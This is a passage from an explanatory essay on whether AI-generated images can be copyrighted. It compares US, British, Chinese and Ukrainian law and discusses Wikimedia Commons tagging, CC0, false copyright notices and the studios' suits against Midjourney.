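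Other critics say the test is unworkable. IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025) describes a brief in Thaler's Supreme Court case that cited Allen's 600 prompts as an example of substantial human work that received no protection. The professors said no US case had yet granted copyright in an AI-generated work, even with such a contribution. But no court had yet ruled on Allen's claim, and by January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made using AI, with the claims limited to what people had contributed.

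### What the Colorado court can decide

McBrayer expected Judge William Martinez to rule in the second or third quarter of 2026. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) still described the case as undecided on July 7, and no report of a ruling seems to have followed. Frankfurt Kurnit says the decision will probably be the first to directly address how much human creative direction is enough for copyright.

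The decision may be narrower than that. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to a federal agency's reading. They still generally respect an agency's findings of fact. Battat (2026) points out that the Office's influence in Allen's case therefore depends on whether authorship is a question of law, of fact or of both. The government treats Allen's lack of control as a factual finding, which the judge should uphold if a reasonable mind could accept the evidence for it. On that basis, a judge could rule for the Office by finding that it could reasonably conclude Allen was not the author, without deciding whether he was.

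In his complaint, Allen asked the court to order the Office to register the picture. According to the government, even if he wins, the judge can only send the application back to the Office to reconsider. Either side could appeal to the Tenth Circuit.

### What a copier can learn from the picture

Lea Bishop, a law professor who filed a brief in *Thaler* supporting neither side, wrote that Americans needed clarity about "what we own and what we may freely copy". For example, a record label that wants Allen's picture for an album cover can't tell by looking at it which parts he determined. The Office couldn't tell either and had to ask him.

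Unusually, the label can compare the unedited Midjourney image with the finished picture, because the government's brief prints them side by side. If the Office is right, the unedited image is in the public domain in the broad sense, and the label can use it without infringing any copyright of Allen's. Using the finished picture is riskier because it includes his Photoshop work, which may be protected even though he never registered it.

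The Office could also be wrong. If a court finds that Allen authored the whole picture, he will have held the copyright since 2022, and anyone who copied the picture in the meantime without permission could have infringed it. In this case, "uncopyrightable" is an agency's legal conclusion about how one picture was made, based on incomplete evidence and now under review by a judge.

Allen has spent four years trying to establish that the picture is his. If he had instead dedicated it to the public domain with a CC0 notice, the label could use it without asking what he had typed into Midjourney. He would either have given up his copyright or never had one, and in both cases he could not sue for copying.

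## Britain, China and Ukraine: other answers to the same question

An AI-generated image can be free to copy in one country and protected in another, because each country generally applies its own law to copying that happens there. Britain gives copyright to computer-generated works without a human author, although its government proposed in March 2026 to stop doing so. Chinese courts have protected some images made from prompts and refused to protect others. Ukraine denies copyright to output that no person shaped, but has created a separate 25-year right in it.

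The legal status of an AI-generated picture can depend on the country. A Chinese designer asked Midjourney for a picture of a children's chair with a jelly texture, shaped like a cute pink butterfly, and did not edit the result. *A Chinese Court Finds that AI-Generated Images Are Not Protected by Copyright* (DLA Piper, Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes her lawsuit over the picture. Suppose people in New York, London and Kyiv had typed the same short prompt in 2026 and received the same picture.

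| Where someone makes and copies the picture | Does it have a copyright? | Who can object to copying? | Until when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No, on the Copyright Office's view of prompts | Nobody who owns the picture as such | Not applicable |
| Britain | Probably | Whoever arranged for its creation, usually the person who wrote the prompt | End of 2076 |
| China | No, according to the courts that heard the designer's case | Nobody under copyright law | Not applicable |
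| Ukraine | No, if no person took a direct part in forming it | The owner or a lawful user of the software | End of 2051 |

### Britain's copyright without a human author

When a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work without a human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. The copyright lasts 50 years, compared with the author's life plus 70 years for an ordinary work.

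Thaler lost in the United States because he told the Copyright Office that no human had made his picture. In Britain he could have said the same and still claimed copyright as the person who arranged for his machine to make it.

The provision is much older than image generators. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lord Young, the minister responsible for the 1988 bill, presented it as the world's first copyright legislation to deal specifically with AI. He wanted companies to be able to invest in AI systems "with confidence". The provision was also meant to cover weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, which were valuable but not clearly protected by copyright at the time.

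It is uncertain who makes the "necessary arrangements" for a picture like the butterfly chair. The government thinks it will usually be the person who enters the prompt. Software developers could argue otherwise by citing *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games*, a 2006 English case in which the judge held that the programmer of a pool video game, not the player, had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. But the government's reading seems better for prompts, because the person who asks for a butterfly chair is trying to design a picture and a player lining up a shot is not. Some developers do not want the copyright anyway. OpenAI told the government that it does not claim copyright in its systems' output.

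A more basic doubt is whether section 9(3) can apply to anything. It covers only original works that have no human author, and the test for originality has changed since 1988. British courts now ask whether a work is its "author's own intellectual creation", reflecting the author's creative choices and "personal touch", a standard inherited from EU law. It is hard to see how a work with no human author could meet that test.

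The government concedes that this looks like a contradiction, but thinks a court would be unlikely to hold that the provision can never apply, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. That is probably right, but no court has explained what an original work without a human author would look like. A London shop that printed the butterfly chair on posters would be relying on a judge to leave the provision without effect.

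### The British proposal to end the protection

After a consultation that began in 2021, the government kept section 9(3) because it could not tell whether removing the provision would help or harm innovation. It consulted again in December 2024 and said it would prefer to remove the protection unless respondents supplied evidence of its benefits.

Britain's consultation on AI and copyright drew 11,520 responses, fewer than half of which addressed computer-generated works. Among the online respondents who did address them, 78 percent opposed keeping the current protection. Many of the responses came from people in the creative industries, often using template letters, so the percentage doesn't measure British opinion. It matters more that AI companies mostly had little to say about the protection, though they might have been expected to defend it.

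Some respondents wanted to reform the right instead. They suggested a term of two to ten years, or a right modeled on the one in sound recordings, which does not depend on creativity. Others wanted the artists whose work had trained the AI to have a share of the rights. A minority answered a question about how removing the right would affect their own organization. Of these, 41 percent expected some harm, and a common worry was confusion about what the law would then protect.

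On March 18, 2026, the UK Government reported "minimal evidence" that anyone actively used the protection or that it had a material effect on creativity and innovation. The Government proposed to keep monitoring it and to remove it unless evidence of its value emerged. AI-assisted works would keep their ordinary copyright.

This was a proposal, and the law does not appear to have changed by early December 2026. In a letter of October 13, a parliamentary committee complained that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it planned to take on AI and copyright, and asked which minister was now responsible (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

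If Parliament repeals section 9(3), newly generated pictures like the butterfly chair will have no copyright in Britain and will be in the public domain in the broad sense. Whether older pictures keep their protection will depend on the wording of the repeal. If they lose it, they will come close to meeting even the narrow definition of the public domain, because they were once under copyright.

Some AI output, including recordings of AI-generated music, would stay out of the public domain in Britain even after repeal. British law separately protects sound recordings, films and broadcasts, whether or not anyone was creative in making them. A recording of an AI-generated song qualifies, just as a recording of birdsong does. After repeal, a musician could perform the AI-generated tune but could not copy the recording without permission.

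### *Li v. Liu*: a Chinese copyright in a prompted image

China has no equivalent of section 9(3), so a claimant there must show that a person created the image. The Beijing Internet Court was the first court to accept such a claim, in *Li v. Liu* (2023).

Li used Stable Diffusion on February 24, 2023 to make a photorealistic portrait of a young woman at dusk. Li posted it on the social media platform Xiaohongshu two days later, labeled as an AI illustration and titled "Tenderness Sent by the Spring Breeze". On March 2, Liu published a poem on another platform, illustrated with the picture, without Li's permission. Liu's copy lacked the watermark that Xiaohongshu adds to downloaded images. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan.

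Li showed the court how the picture was made. Li chose two models that other people had shared online, then entered a list of terms for what the picture should contain, including reddish-brown braids, "golden hour" light and film grain, and a much longer list of things to avoid. Li also set the picture's height, the number of processing steps, how closely the software should follow the prompt, and the seed, a number that fixes the random starting point so that the same instructions produce the same picture.

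The first picture was not what Li wanted, so Li reduced the influence of one of the models, then changed the seed by one, and finally added terms such as "shy" and "cool pose" and a request that the woman look at the camera. Liu used the fourth picture.

The court found that the picture reflected Li's "intellectual achievements", the phrase that defines a work in Chinese copyright law. Li had decided how to present the woman, chosen and ordered the terms, adjusted the settings and selected the final image. The court accepted that the software had essentially drawn the lines and colors. It still considered the picture original because Li had designed its elements through the prompts, determined its composition through the settings, and shown aesthetic judgment in the later changes.

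The U.S. Copyright Office summarizes the ruling as relying on Li's selection of "over 150 prompts". This makes the process sound more like Jason Allen's 624 attempts than it was. The figure appears to count individual terms, and Li generated only four pictures. Most of the terms were on the list of things to avoid, nearly all of which Li had copied from another user's forum post.

#### The same comparison with the opposite result

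The US government argues against Allen by comparing a person who writes prompts to a client who commissions a painting. The Beijing court considered the same comparison. It agreed that the painter, not the client, is normally the author, but thought this was because a painter has a will and makes their own choices. An AI model has no will and cannot be an author under Chinese law, so there was no second creator with a claim against Li's. The court concluded that Li had used a tool, much as a photographer uses a smartphone.

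The absence of another author does not show that Li made the creative choices, since perhaps nobody did. American law allows for that possibility, but the Beijing court was less willing to, partly because it saw copyright as a way to encourage people to create with the newest tools.

Li had given the court the prompts and settings, the kind of evidence that Allen withheld from the Copyright Office. Li also showed at the hearing that changing them changed the picture, but this proves only that Li influenced the result. Changing the seed by one also produced a different picture, yet choosing 2692150199 over 2692150200 doesn't express an idea about how a woman should look. Li's added request for the woman to face the camera is better evidence of authorship, because it specified a visible feature.

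The court ordered Liu to post a public apology for at least 24 hours and pay 500 yuan (about $70), the legal minimum. Liu had argued that AI pictures were nearly worthless, and had found a set of more than 12,000 pictures of women on sale for 9.9 yuan.

The apology is more relevant than the money to the question of what people can freely take. The court held that Liu had infringed Li's right to be credited, because the missing watermark had carried Li's user number, and also Li's right to distribute the picture online. Someone who had read only American news reports might have assumed that an image labeled "AI illustration" could be used without permission or credit.

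### Why later Chinese claims failed

Other Chinese courts followed *Li v. Liu* at first. *Another Chinese Court Finds that AI-Generated Images Can Be Protected by Copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Changshu People's Court granted copyright in an image of half a heart on similar reasoning. *Intellectual Property 2026* (Chambers, 2026) adds a ruling from Wuhan and says that courts had begun to demand more evidence by 2025.

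The butterfly chair case shows the stricter approach. The designer had posted three chair pictures on Xiaohongshu with her prompt, hoping to interest furniture manufacturers. After talks with one group of companies failed, the companies used her prompt to generate similar designs, modified them several times and sold the chairs. She asked for 200,000 yuan and the destruction of their stock.

The Zhangjiagang People's Court ruled against her in March 2025, and an appeals court upheld the decision. The court said users must document how they made an image and show that their choices and modifications altered the AI's initial output. She had used the first results without changing them. When she tried to recreate them with almost identical prompts, Midjourney produced noticeably different chairs, which the court took as a sign that the designs were not her own.

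Technology's Legal Edge argues that the Chinese courts have applied the same principle in each case, and that the results differ because the earlier claimants refined their images while the designer did not. That explains most of the difference, but the designer's failure to recreate her chair is weaker evidence than the court thought. Li could reproduce the portrait because Li had the seed, which is a matter of record-keeping, not creativity. Saving the seed would have let the designer recreate the chair without giving her any more control over its appearance.

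A copyright claim can also fail without any finding that the image lacked a human author. In a case from the court that decided *Li v. Liu*, a content creator named Zhou sued a company over an image of a crystal cat pendant. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, Zhou had kept no record of the original process and offered a later simulation made with the same software. The court ruled for the company because this did not prove authorship, and an appeals court agreed. If Zhou had kept the prompts and drafts, the same picture might have had a copyright, so the ruling is a poor basis for treating it as public domain.

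Barry Sookman's *Copyright in AI Prompts* (2026) discusses a Chinese ruling of November 6, 2025 that six sets of Midjourney prompts had no copyright, so copying them was not infringement. The court suggested that a more elaborate and specific set could qualify. The author of such a set could own copyright in the prompts without owning copyright in the picture they produced.

Chinese law was still developing in the autumn of 2026. MLex's *Chinese court sets layered originality test for AI copyright protection* (2026) reported on September 2 that a court had set a structured test for human creativity in AI output, but described the question as unsettled. On September 7 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes, some of them on intellectual property. IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* describes the provisions as a national benchmark. Lower-court rulings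 such as *Li v. Liu* never bound other courts, and they are now even less reliable for predicting how later cases will be decided.

### Czechia, India and Japan

Most countries that have considered the question require a human author. In an early European case, a court in Prague held that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could not be the author of a picture. The person who had used it lost his claim because his only evidence that the picture came from his prompt was his own statement. The case is closer to the cat pendant case than to *Thaler*, because with better evidence the court might have faced the harder question of whether the prompt was enough to make him the author.

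India has a provision similar to section 9(3). It treats "the person who causes the work to be created" as the author of a computer-generated work. India's copyright office has applied the law to AI inconsistently. In 2020 it registered *Suryast*, the van Gogh-style picture that the US Copyright Office later refused to register, and listed the AI tool as a co-author. A year later it issued a notice withdrawing the registration. Hong Kong and New Zealand also have provisions like Britain's, and it is equally unclear how they apply to generative AI.

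Under Japan's guidelines of May 2024, the relevant factors are how detailed the user's instructions were, how many attempts the user made, whether the user chose among several results and what the user changed afterwards. Allen's 624 attempts might therefore help him more in Japan than in the United States.

### Ukraine's 25-year right

Ukraine's approach differs from those of Britain and the United States. Under its Law on Copyright and Related Rights, in force since January 1, 2023, material without a human author is not an original work and has no copyright. But Article 33 creates a sui generis right in what it calls non-original objects generated by computer programs.

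An object qualifies if a program generated it without a person's direct participation and it differs from existing similar objects. Works that people create with the help of computer technology do not qualify, because they can have ordinary copyright. The right arises when the program generates the object and lasts 25 years from January 1 of the following year. It includes the economic rights to control use but no moral rights, such as the right to be named as the author.

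The possible owners are the program's lawful users and the people who hold the rights in the program, including its authors, their heirs and those who have bought the rights. For the butterfly chair, that could mean Midjourney or its customer. Ideally, their contract would settle any dispute between them. It is also uncertain whether typing a short prompt counts as direct participation. If it does, the chair falls outside Article 33, and if the prompt is also too slight for copyright, the chair has no protection.

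The public domain is usually defined as everything that copyright does not protect. By that definition, an image covered by Article 33 would be in the public domain in Ukraine, even though its owner can prevent copying for 25 years. *Black's Law Dictionary* avoids this odd result by requiring freedom from all intellectual property rights. "Uncopyrightable" is accurate on any definition, but a Ukrainian publisher cannot tell from it whether the image is free to use.

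### Whether AI output should stay free

Ukraine's choice shows that a legislature can accept the human authorship requirement and still give AI output an owner. Scholars were debating whether this was desirable long before image generators existed. In the mid-1980s, Pamela Samuelson, who later counted thirteen definitions of the public domain, analyzed the ownership of computer-generated works. She expected resistance to leaving such works free for anyone to use, because legislators and courts favored more intellectual property. Techdirt's *US Copyright Office Gets It Right (Again)* quotes her account of people who found the idea "an anathema" and insisted that "Rights must be given to someone".

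Techdirt uses the passage to argue that AI output belongs in the public domain, but Samuelson concluded at the time that the program's user should generally have the rights. By 2023 she was skeptical of new protection. She and other law professors told the Copyright Office that AI systems work "without regard to incentives", and they opposed a sui generis right.

Elmahjub makes the fullest philosophical case for leaving AI output free for anyone to use. He treats the public domain as the default and copyright as an exception that needs a clear public benefit, so anyone who wants protection for raw AI output has to justify it. He then argues that the three usual justifications for copyright fail here: the incentive to create, the moral claim that comes from labor, and the bond between a work and its author's personality. Each assumes that a person produced the expression, but in his view a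 prompt only starts a statistical prediction that can lead to countless different results. He accepts that people may deserve copyright in what they add.

Much depends on his starting point, since someone who thinks that valuable things should normally have owners would put the burden of proof on the other side. His claim that AI "severs" the causal chain between a person's intention and the result is also too strong, since Li asked for reddish-brown braids and a woman facing the camera. His claim that influencing a picture is not the same as authoring it is more convincing. It is also the best objection to the British rule, which rewards the person who arranged for a picture regardless of what they contributed to it.

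#### Would a new right encourage anyone?

Supporters of protecting AI-generated output told the U.S. Copyright Office that protection would lead people to produce more works, which would benefit the public. Some favored a sui generis right because Congress could give it a shorter term than copyright and state clearly who owned it. Others warned that creative businesses would move to countries with friendlier laws.

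The Office replied in 2025 that software needs no incentive and that the companies developing it already have patents, trade secrets, copyright in their code and the advantage of being first. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said "very little to no innovation" in generative AI came from the hope of owning the output. The Office also noted that the special rights Congress had created earlier for chip layouts and boat hulls had seen limited use. On foreign competition, it said that the United States was bound by its own Constitution and that no large gap in protection had yet emerged.

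The point about software leaves open whether a user or a company might still need a reason to spend money on generating and selecting good images. But generating an image costs so little that its maker can usually profit even if others copy it. Britain had offered the right for nearly four decades when its government found minimal evidence that anyone actively used it, while the United States and China attracted more AI investment without such a right. Uncertainty about section 9(3) may have put some people off, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it supports the Office's position. The feared gap in protection has also narrowed since the Office wrote, because Britain has proposed dropping its rule and Chinese courts are asking for more proof.

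The Office's other main concern was that protected AI output would crowd out human work. It cited Universal Music Group's complaint that an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks were diluting the royalties of human musicians. Those tracks appeared without a new right, which weakens this argument against creating one. Denying protection removes one reason to produce such material, but it also lets anyone copy it for free, which may make it even harder for human artists to compete with.

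#### Would a new right make the law clearer?

Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub told the Office that uncertainty about ownership makes work created with AI less commercially viable. Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, proposed a legal presumption that the owner of an AI system is the author of its output. The Office answered that courts would still have to examine how people made each work, so legislation could do little to clarify the law.

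If all AI output carried a right, a copier would at least know to look for an owner. But Britain and Ukraine still have to separate AI-assisted works from wholly AI-generated ones, because the two kinds are protected for different lengths of time and may have different owners. A London publisher who wants to use the butterfly chair picture can assume it is probably under copyright. To find out when that copyright ends and whom to pay, the publisher has to ask how much of the picture a person made. A New York publisher has to ask the same question before using it for free.

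## Labelling AI images as public domain: Wikimedia Commons and CC0

Wikimedia Commons, the free media library behind Wikipedia, was calling pictures without a human author "public domain" a decade before AI image generators became popular. The best-known examples are photographs that crested macaques on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi took of themselves in 2011, using British wildlife photographer David Slater's equipment. Newspapers published them that July, and within days a volunteer copied them to Commons, explaining that the pictures had "no human author in whom copyright is vested".

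Slater asked the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, to take the photographs down. An administrator removed them at first, but volunteers restored them after a discussion, and in 2014 the Foundation refused Slater's request. It reasoned that only a human can hold a copyright, and that when no human can hold the copyright in a work, the work "falls into the public domain". That December, the US Copyright Office listed "a photograph taken by a monkey" among the things it would not register.

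Slater disputed that the monkey was the only creator. He said he had put the camera on a tripod, chosen a wide-angle lens, set the autofocus and flash, and held the tripod while the macaques played with the remote shutter release. If so, he made some of the kinds of choices that made Napoleon Sarony the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde, although the macaque supplied the pose and the moment. The Office's example mentions only who took the picture, not who set up the camera, so it does not cover this possibility.

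In 2015 the animal rights organization PETA tried to win the copyright for the monkey, a macaque it called Naruto, by suing Slater, his company and the website he had used to publish a book of the photographs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the claim in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) because the Copyright Act does not expressly authorize animals to sue. The court added that the Act's references to an author's widow and children imply a human author, a point the D.C. Circuit later made about machines.

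The court decided only who may sue and did not consider whether Slater had a copyright. It described his camera as unattended, but judges at that stage of a case accept the facts alleged in the complaint. No US court has ruled against Slater's own claim, so an American publisher who copies the photographs is relying on Wikimedia's view of how they were taken.

### From "no human author" to "public domain"

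Wikimedia Commons accepts only files that carry a free license or are in the public domain in both the United States and the source country. If nobody owned the copyright in the macaque photographs, nobody could license them, so Commons could keep them only as public domain files.

Another Wikimedia Commons label, *Template:PD-ineligible*, states the same inference explicitly. It is for material that contains no original authorship, and it declares a file "ineligible for copyright and therefore in the public domain". This inference is correct only if "public domain" is used in its broad sense.

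### The PD-algorithm tag

Commons volunteers wrote a page of advice on AI images in 2022. They voted in June 2024 to make it an official guideline, according to Wikimedia Commons' *Village pump/Proposals/Archive/2024/06* (2024). By then editors had cited the page in dozens of deletion discussions. Under the guideline, Wikimedia Commons' *AI-generated media*, uploaders should put the PD-algorithm tag on every AI-generated file unless a human has substantially modified it or it clearly derives from a particular work that AI did not make. The tag labels the file as public domain on the grounds that it "does not contain sufficient human authorship to support a copyright claim".

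This label applies the Copyright Office's view of wholly AI-generated output, and anyone can attach it. The guideline uses *Zarya of the Dawn* to show the label's limits, and tells uploaders to check that a file does not contain human contributions that copyright could protect. It also encourages them to publish the prompt, which gives later users some evidence of how the image was made, of the kind Jason Allen refused to give the Office.

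The guideline also warns that most image generators were trained on copyrighted pictures and that their output can reproduce major elements of those pictures. Images that imitate a named artist or show characters from films and games are especially risky, and volunteers may delete them. In those cases, the person who typed the prompt may have no copyright, as the tag indicates, but somebody else does.

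The guideline also warns that Commons may have to delete an image generated in Britain, where computer-generated works can have copyright. It gives a similar warning about Hong Kong, and cites *Li v. Liu* to show that a Chinese court may protect an image generated from a prompt. It therefore recommends adding a free license alongside the PD-algorithm tag, so that Commons can keep the image if it turns out to have copyright in Britain.

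In an October 2025 bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator, *Do not have editors choose a license for AI-generated work*, an editor complained that the upload form makes people choose a license even after they have said that AI generated the file. The editor said the finished page then contradicts itself, because it has a tag denying that there is a copyright holder next to a license that begins "I, the copyright holder of this work". Another contributor defended the license as a backup for Britain and Hong Kong. The editor asked whether the relevant country was the user's or the AI company's, and got no answer. In November the volunteers had still not agreed on a solution.

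Both sides have a point, and better wording would satisfy both. The uploader only needs to license any rights they may have, without claiming to have any.

Midjourney's ban on commercial use by its free customers may bind a customer who agreed to it, just as Suno's terms may bind its users. The guideline is therefore less convincing when it suggests that, because the images have no copyright, Midjourney probably cannot enforce the ban. Its view that a breach is a matter between the customer and the company is sounder.

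A missing tag is not evidence that a person made the image. A contributor to Wikimedia Phabricator pointed out in April 2026 that the tag depends on the uploader, so AI images can get onto the site without it.

### What CC0 gives up

The PD-algorithm tag describes a file's status, while CC0, a dedication published by Creative Commons, waives any copyright or related rights that the person applying it holds in the file. CC0's legal text includes fallback terms in case a court rejects the waiver.

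The first is a waiver. According to the text on the Creative Commons website, the person applying CC0 permanently surrenders all their copyright and related rights in the work, in every country and for every purpose, including commercial use. Related rights include moral rights, database rights and the person's own publicity and privacy rights. A photographer who puts CC0 on a self-portrait cannot later use those rights to object to a company using it in an advertisement.

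If any part of the waiver is legally invalid, as it may be for moral rights in some countries, CC0 gives everyone a free, irrevocable license with no conditions. If part of that license is also invalid, the person who applied CC0 has still promised not to exercise the remaining rights or sue over them.

CC0 comes without a warranty, so the person applying it does not promise that they own the work, made it or obtained anyone else's permission. Creative Commons' *CC0 FAQ* compares it to a quitclaim, a document in which someone gives up whatever interest they have in land without promising that they have any.

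The waiver also doesn't cover trademarks or patents, so a company can put CC0 on a drawing of its mascot and still stop others from using the mascot as a brand. It doesn't affect other people's rights either. A record producer who applies CC0 to a recording gives up their own rights in it, but the composer still owns the music.

Creative Commons has a separate tool, the Public Domain Mark, for works that are already free of copyright. According to Creative Commons' *PDM FAQ*, anyone may attach the Mark to a work they believe has no known copyright restrictions anywhere in the world, usually a very old one. Attaching the Mark doesn't waive any rights and has no legal effect. Creative Commons once had a single tool for both dedicating and marking works, but withdrew it partly because the combination confused people.

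The Public Domain Mark does not suit AI images well. Creative Commons advises against using it on works that are free in some countries but known to be restricted in others, such as US government works. An image made from a single prompt has the same mixed status as long as Britain protects computer-generated works.

*Understanding CC Licenses and Generative AI* (Creative Commons, 2023) encourages people to use CC0 for works made with AI that do not involve "a significant degree of human creativity", to make the works' status clear to others. For works with more human input, any Creative Commons license can cover the person's own contribution. Creative Commons made an image of a statue partly with DALL-E and followed this advice by dedicating "any rights it holds" in the image to the public. This wording avoids the contradiction on Wikimedia Commons because it does not imply that any rights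 exist.

In September 2026, Creative Commons reviewed its general licensing advice in light of AI and reported in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* that the advice had not substantially changed.

### CC0 on an image from one prompt

If a user in Chicago generates a picture of a lighthouse from a single prompt and posts it online under CC0, the effect of CC0 depends on facts that are not visible in the picture.

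| Circumstances | What the user owns | What CC0 does |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the unedited picture in the United States | Nothing, on the Copyright Office's view | Nothing, because there is no copyright to waive |
| Someone copies it in Britain | Probably a copyright, for having arranged for the picture | Gives up that copyright |
| The user had repainted the lighthouse by hand | A copyright in the repainted parts, if they are original enough | Gives up that copyright |
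| The picture reproduces much of a photographer's work | No rights in the photographer's work | Leaves the photographer free to sue |
| The user found the picture online, and another person had made and edited it | Nothing | Leaves the other person free to sue |

CC0 has no legal effect in the first row, but it is still useful because a stranger cannot tell which row applies. Without it, a calendar publisher who wants the lighthouse image would have to ask what the user typed, whether they edited the result and where they were at the time. With CC0, the publisher doesn't need those answers, because the user has waived any copyright of their own. The publisher still has to consider the last two rows, and Creative Commons advises anyone in doubt to investigate before using a CC0 work.

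CC0 also works better here than a license that requires credit, because under CC0 neither American nor British publishers have to credit the user. Under a Creative Commons license that requires credit, a British publisher might have to give it when printing the unedited lighthouse image. An American publisher probably would not, because Creative Commons licenses do not regulate uses for which nobody needs permission.

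CC0's legal text defines a "Work" as an original work of authorship or a database, and on the American view the lighthouse image is neither. The definition makes no difference in the United States, where there is nothing to waive. It could matter in Ukraine, whose 25-year right covers computer-generated objects because they are not original. A court would probably still hold the user to the waiver, since it also covers "similar, equivalent or corresponding rights throughout the world" and its purpose is obvious.

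The waiver also covers future claims. If Congress created a right in AI-generated images and applied it to existing ones, the publisher could argue that the user had already waived it. The PD-algorithm tag would help less because, although it could be evidence that the uploader contributed very little, it contains no promise about rights that might arise later.

CC0 is irrevocable, so the user should be sure before applying it. Someone who spent a week repainting the lighthouse in an AI image, then applied CC0 because they mistakenly thought no AI image could be copyrighted, would give up a copyright they held.

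### "All rights reserved" on an image nobody authored

The user might instead post the unedited lighthouse image with the words "all rights reserved". This creates no copyright, but it may persuade people to pay for a license they do not need. The law professor Jason Mazzone calls such false claims of copyright "copyfraud".

False copyright notices can be a crime in the United States. Section 506(c) of the Copyright Act (OpenJurist, *17 USC 506*) applies to anyone who, with fraudulent intent, puts a copyright notice or "words of the same purport" on an article knowing that the notice is false. "All rights reserved" could well count as such words. The section also covers anyone who distributes or imports such articles with the same knowledge and intent. The maximum fine is $2,500. Private parties cannot sue under this section, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Copyright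 Notices*, so a publisher who paid for a worthless license would have to persuade a prosecutor to act or find another legal claim.

Prosecutors would also struggle to prove that the user knew the notice was false. Allen believes that his prompts made him an author, and many other people who use image generators probably agree. On a website with British readers, the notice may even be true for some of them. Kashtanova could accurately print a copyright notice on the cover of *Zarya*, although most of the pictures inside have no protection. The clearest offender would be someone who sells licenses to a picture while knowing that no human shaped it and that it therefore has no copyright in the United States.

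Section 1202 of the Act, which private parties can enforce, covers false copyright management information, such as the wrong owner's name attached to a work. But the person responsible must intend to induce or conceal infringement, as JURIST's *US Supreme Court declines to review dismissal of copyright metadata removal lawsuit* (2023) explains. That requirement is hard to meet for the lighthouse image, because it has no copyright to infringe.

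The photographer Carol Highsmith sued the stock photo company Getty Images for $1 billion over pictures she had given to the public. According to TorrentFreak's *$1bn Getty Images Public Domain Photograph Dispute is Over*, she had discovered that Getty and its affiliates were offering more than 18,000 of them. In its motion to dismiss, *Getty Highsmith*, Getty argued that a section 1202 claim required infringement and that nobody could infringe public domain photographs. The judge dismissed all her federal copyright claims in October 2016. MTLR's *Getty Images v. the Public Domain* (2017), written before the judge had released an opinion, inferred that he accepted Getty's defense that businesses routinely make money from public domain works. The parties settled the remaining state-law claims.

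Even a claimant who owns copyrights must show that the defendant had the required state of mind. Getty later brought its own claim of false copyright information against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Loeb & Loeb's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd* (2026) reports that the court found Getty had not adequately alleged this, but let its trademark claims proceed.

The user takes a bigger risk by acting on the notice. The law firm Finnegan notes that knowingly making a false statement of material fact in a registration application is a crime. A user who falsely told the Copyright Office that they had painted the lighthouse by hand could therefore be prosecuted, as well as refused registration.

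The user could also send an online shop a formal demand to remove the publisher's calendars. Under section 512(f), in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 5*, someone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement in such a demand is liable for the resulting damages. The publisher could sue under it for lost sales, but would have to prove that the user knew the claim was false.

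## Disney v. Midjourney: generated images that contain other people's characters

A picture that has no copyright of its own can still infringe someone else's. If a Midjourney user types "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" and gets a picture of Yoda, the user probably has no copyright in it, but Disney still owns the copyright in Yoda. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over such pictures in a California federal court on June 11, 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed on September 4. The court has combined the two suits. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have decided whether the pictures infringe.

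### The sample pictures

Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) prints Midjourney's pictures beside the studios' own characters. Most of the prompts named a character, such as "Bart Simpson riding a skateboard", but some did not. The prompt "Pixar" produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.*, and "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man. In Warner Bros. Discovery's *Complaint* (2025), "classic comic book superhero battle" produced Superman, Batman and the Flash. These examples suggest that a user can get a copyrighted character without asking for one, but they do not show how often general prompts have this result, because the studios chose them.

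The studios mainly claim that Midjourney itself infringed, first by copying their films and shows to train its models and then by generating and displaying pictures of their characters. In case Midjourney argues that its users made the copies, the studios also claim that it is liable for what its users did. They are asking for up to $150,000 for each work infringed and an order barring Midjourney from offering its service without copyright filters.

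Midjourney already blocks nudity and some violence, so the studios argue that it could block their characters too. Warner adds that Midjourney's video service at first refused to animate many pictures of Warner's characters. According to the complaint, Midjourney lifted that block in August 2025 and promised subscribers "fewer blocked jobs". If Warner can prove this, it will be strong evidence that Midjourney knew what its service was producing.

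### Why the lack of an author is no defense

Under *Feist*, a copyright owner who sues must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work. Neither requirement depends on whether the copy has a copyright of its own. A photocopy of a novel can infringe even though the photocopier adds no authorship. The plaintiffs make the same point about AI in their complaint against Midjourney, saying that the choice of technology "does not make it any less infringing".

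The studios also need copyright in the characters themselves, since most of the sample prompts asked for new scenes. The leading case in California is *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), about a mechanic who sold full-size replicas of the Batmobile. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright protects a character that has physical as well as conceptual qualities, is recognizable wherever it appears and is especially distinctive. The Batmobile met that test, so the replicas infringed. If a real car may infringe the copyright in a comic-book character, a generated picture may too. Yoda and Superman should pass the test easily, but an ordinary knight in armor would not.

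The human authorship requirement therefore rules out the user as an owner of the Yoda picture, but not Disney. Everything the AI added, such as the background, may be uncopyrightable. But the picture as a whole is not in the public domain in either sense, because it contains protected material.

Under section 103(a) of the Copyright Act, someone who uses a copyrighted work unlawfully gets no copyright in any part of the new work where that material appears. A fan who paints Yoda by hand without permission or a valid defense may therefore have little more copyright in the painting than a Midjourney user has in a generated image of him.

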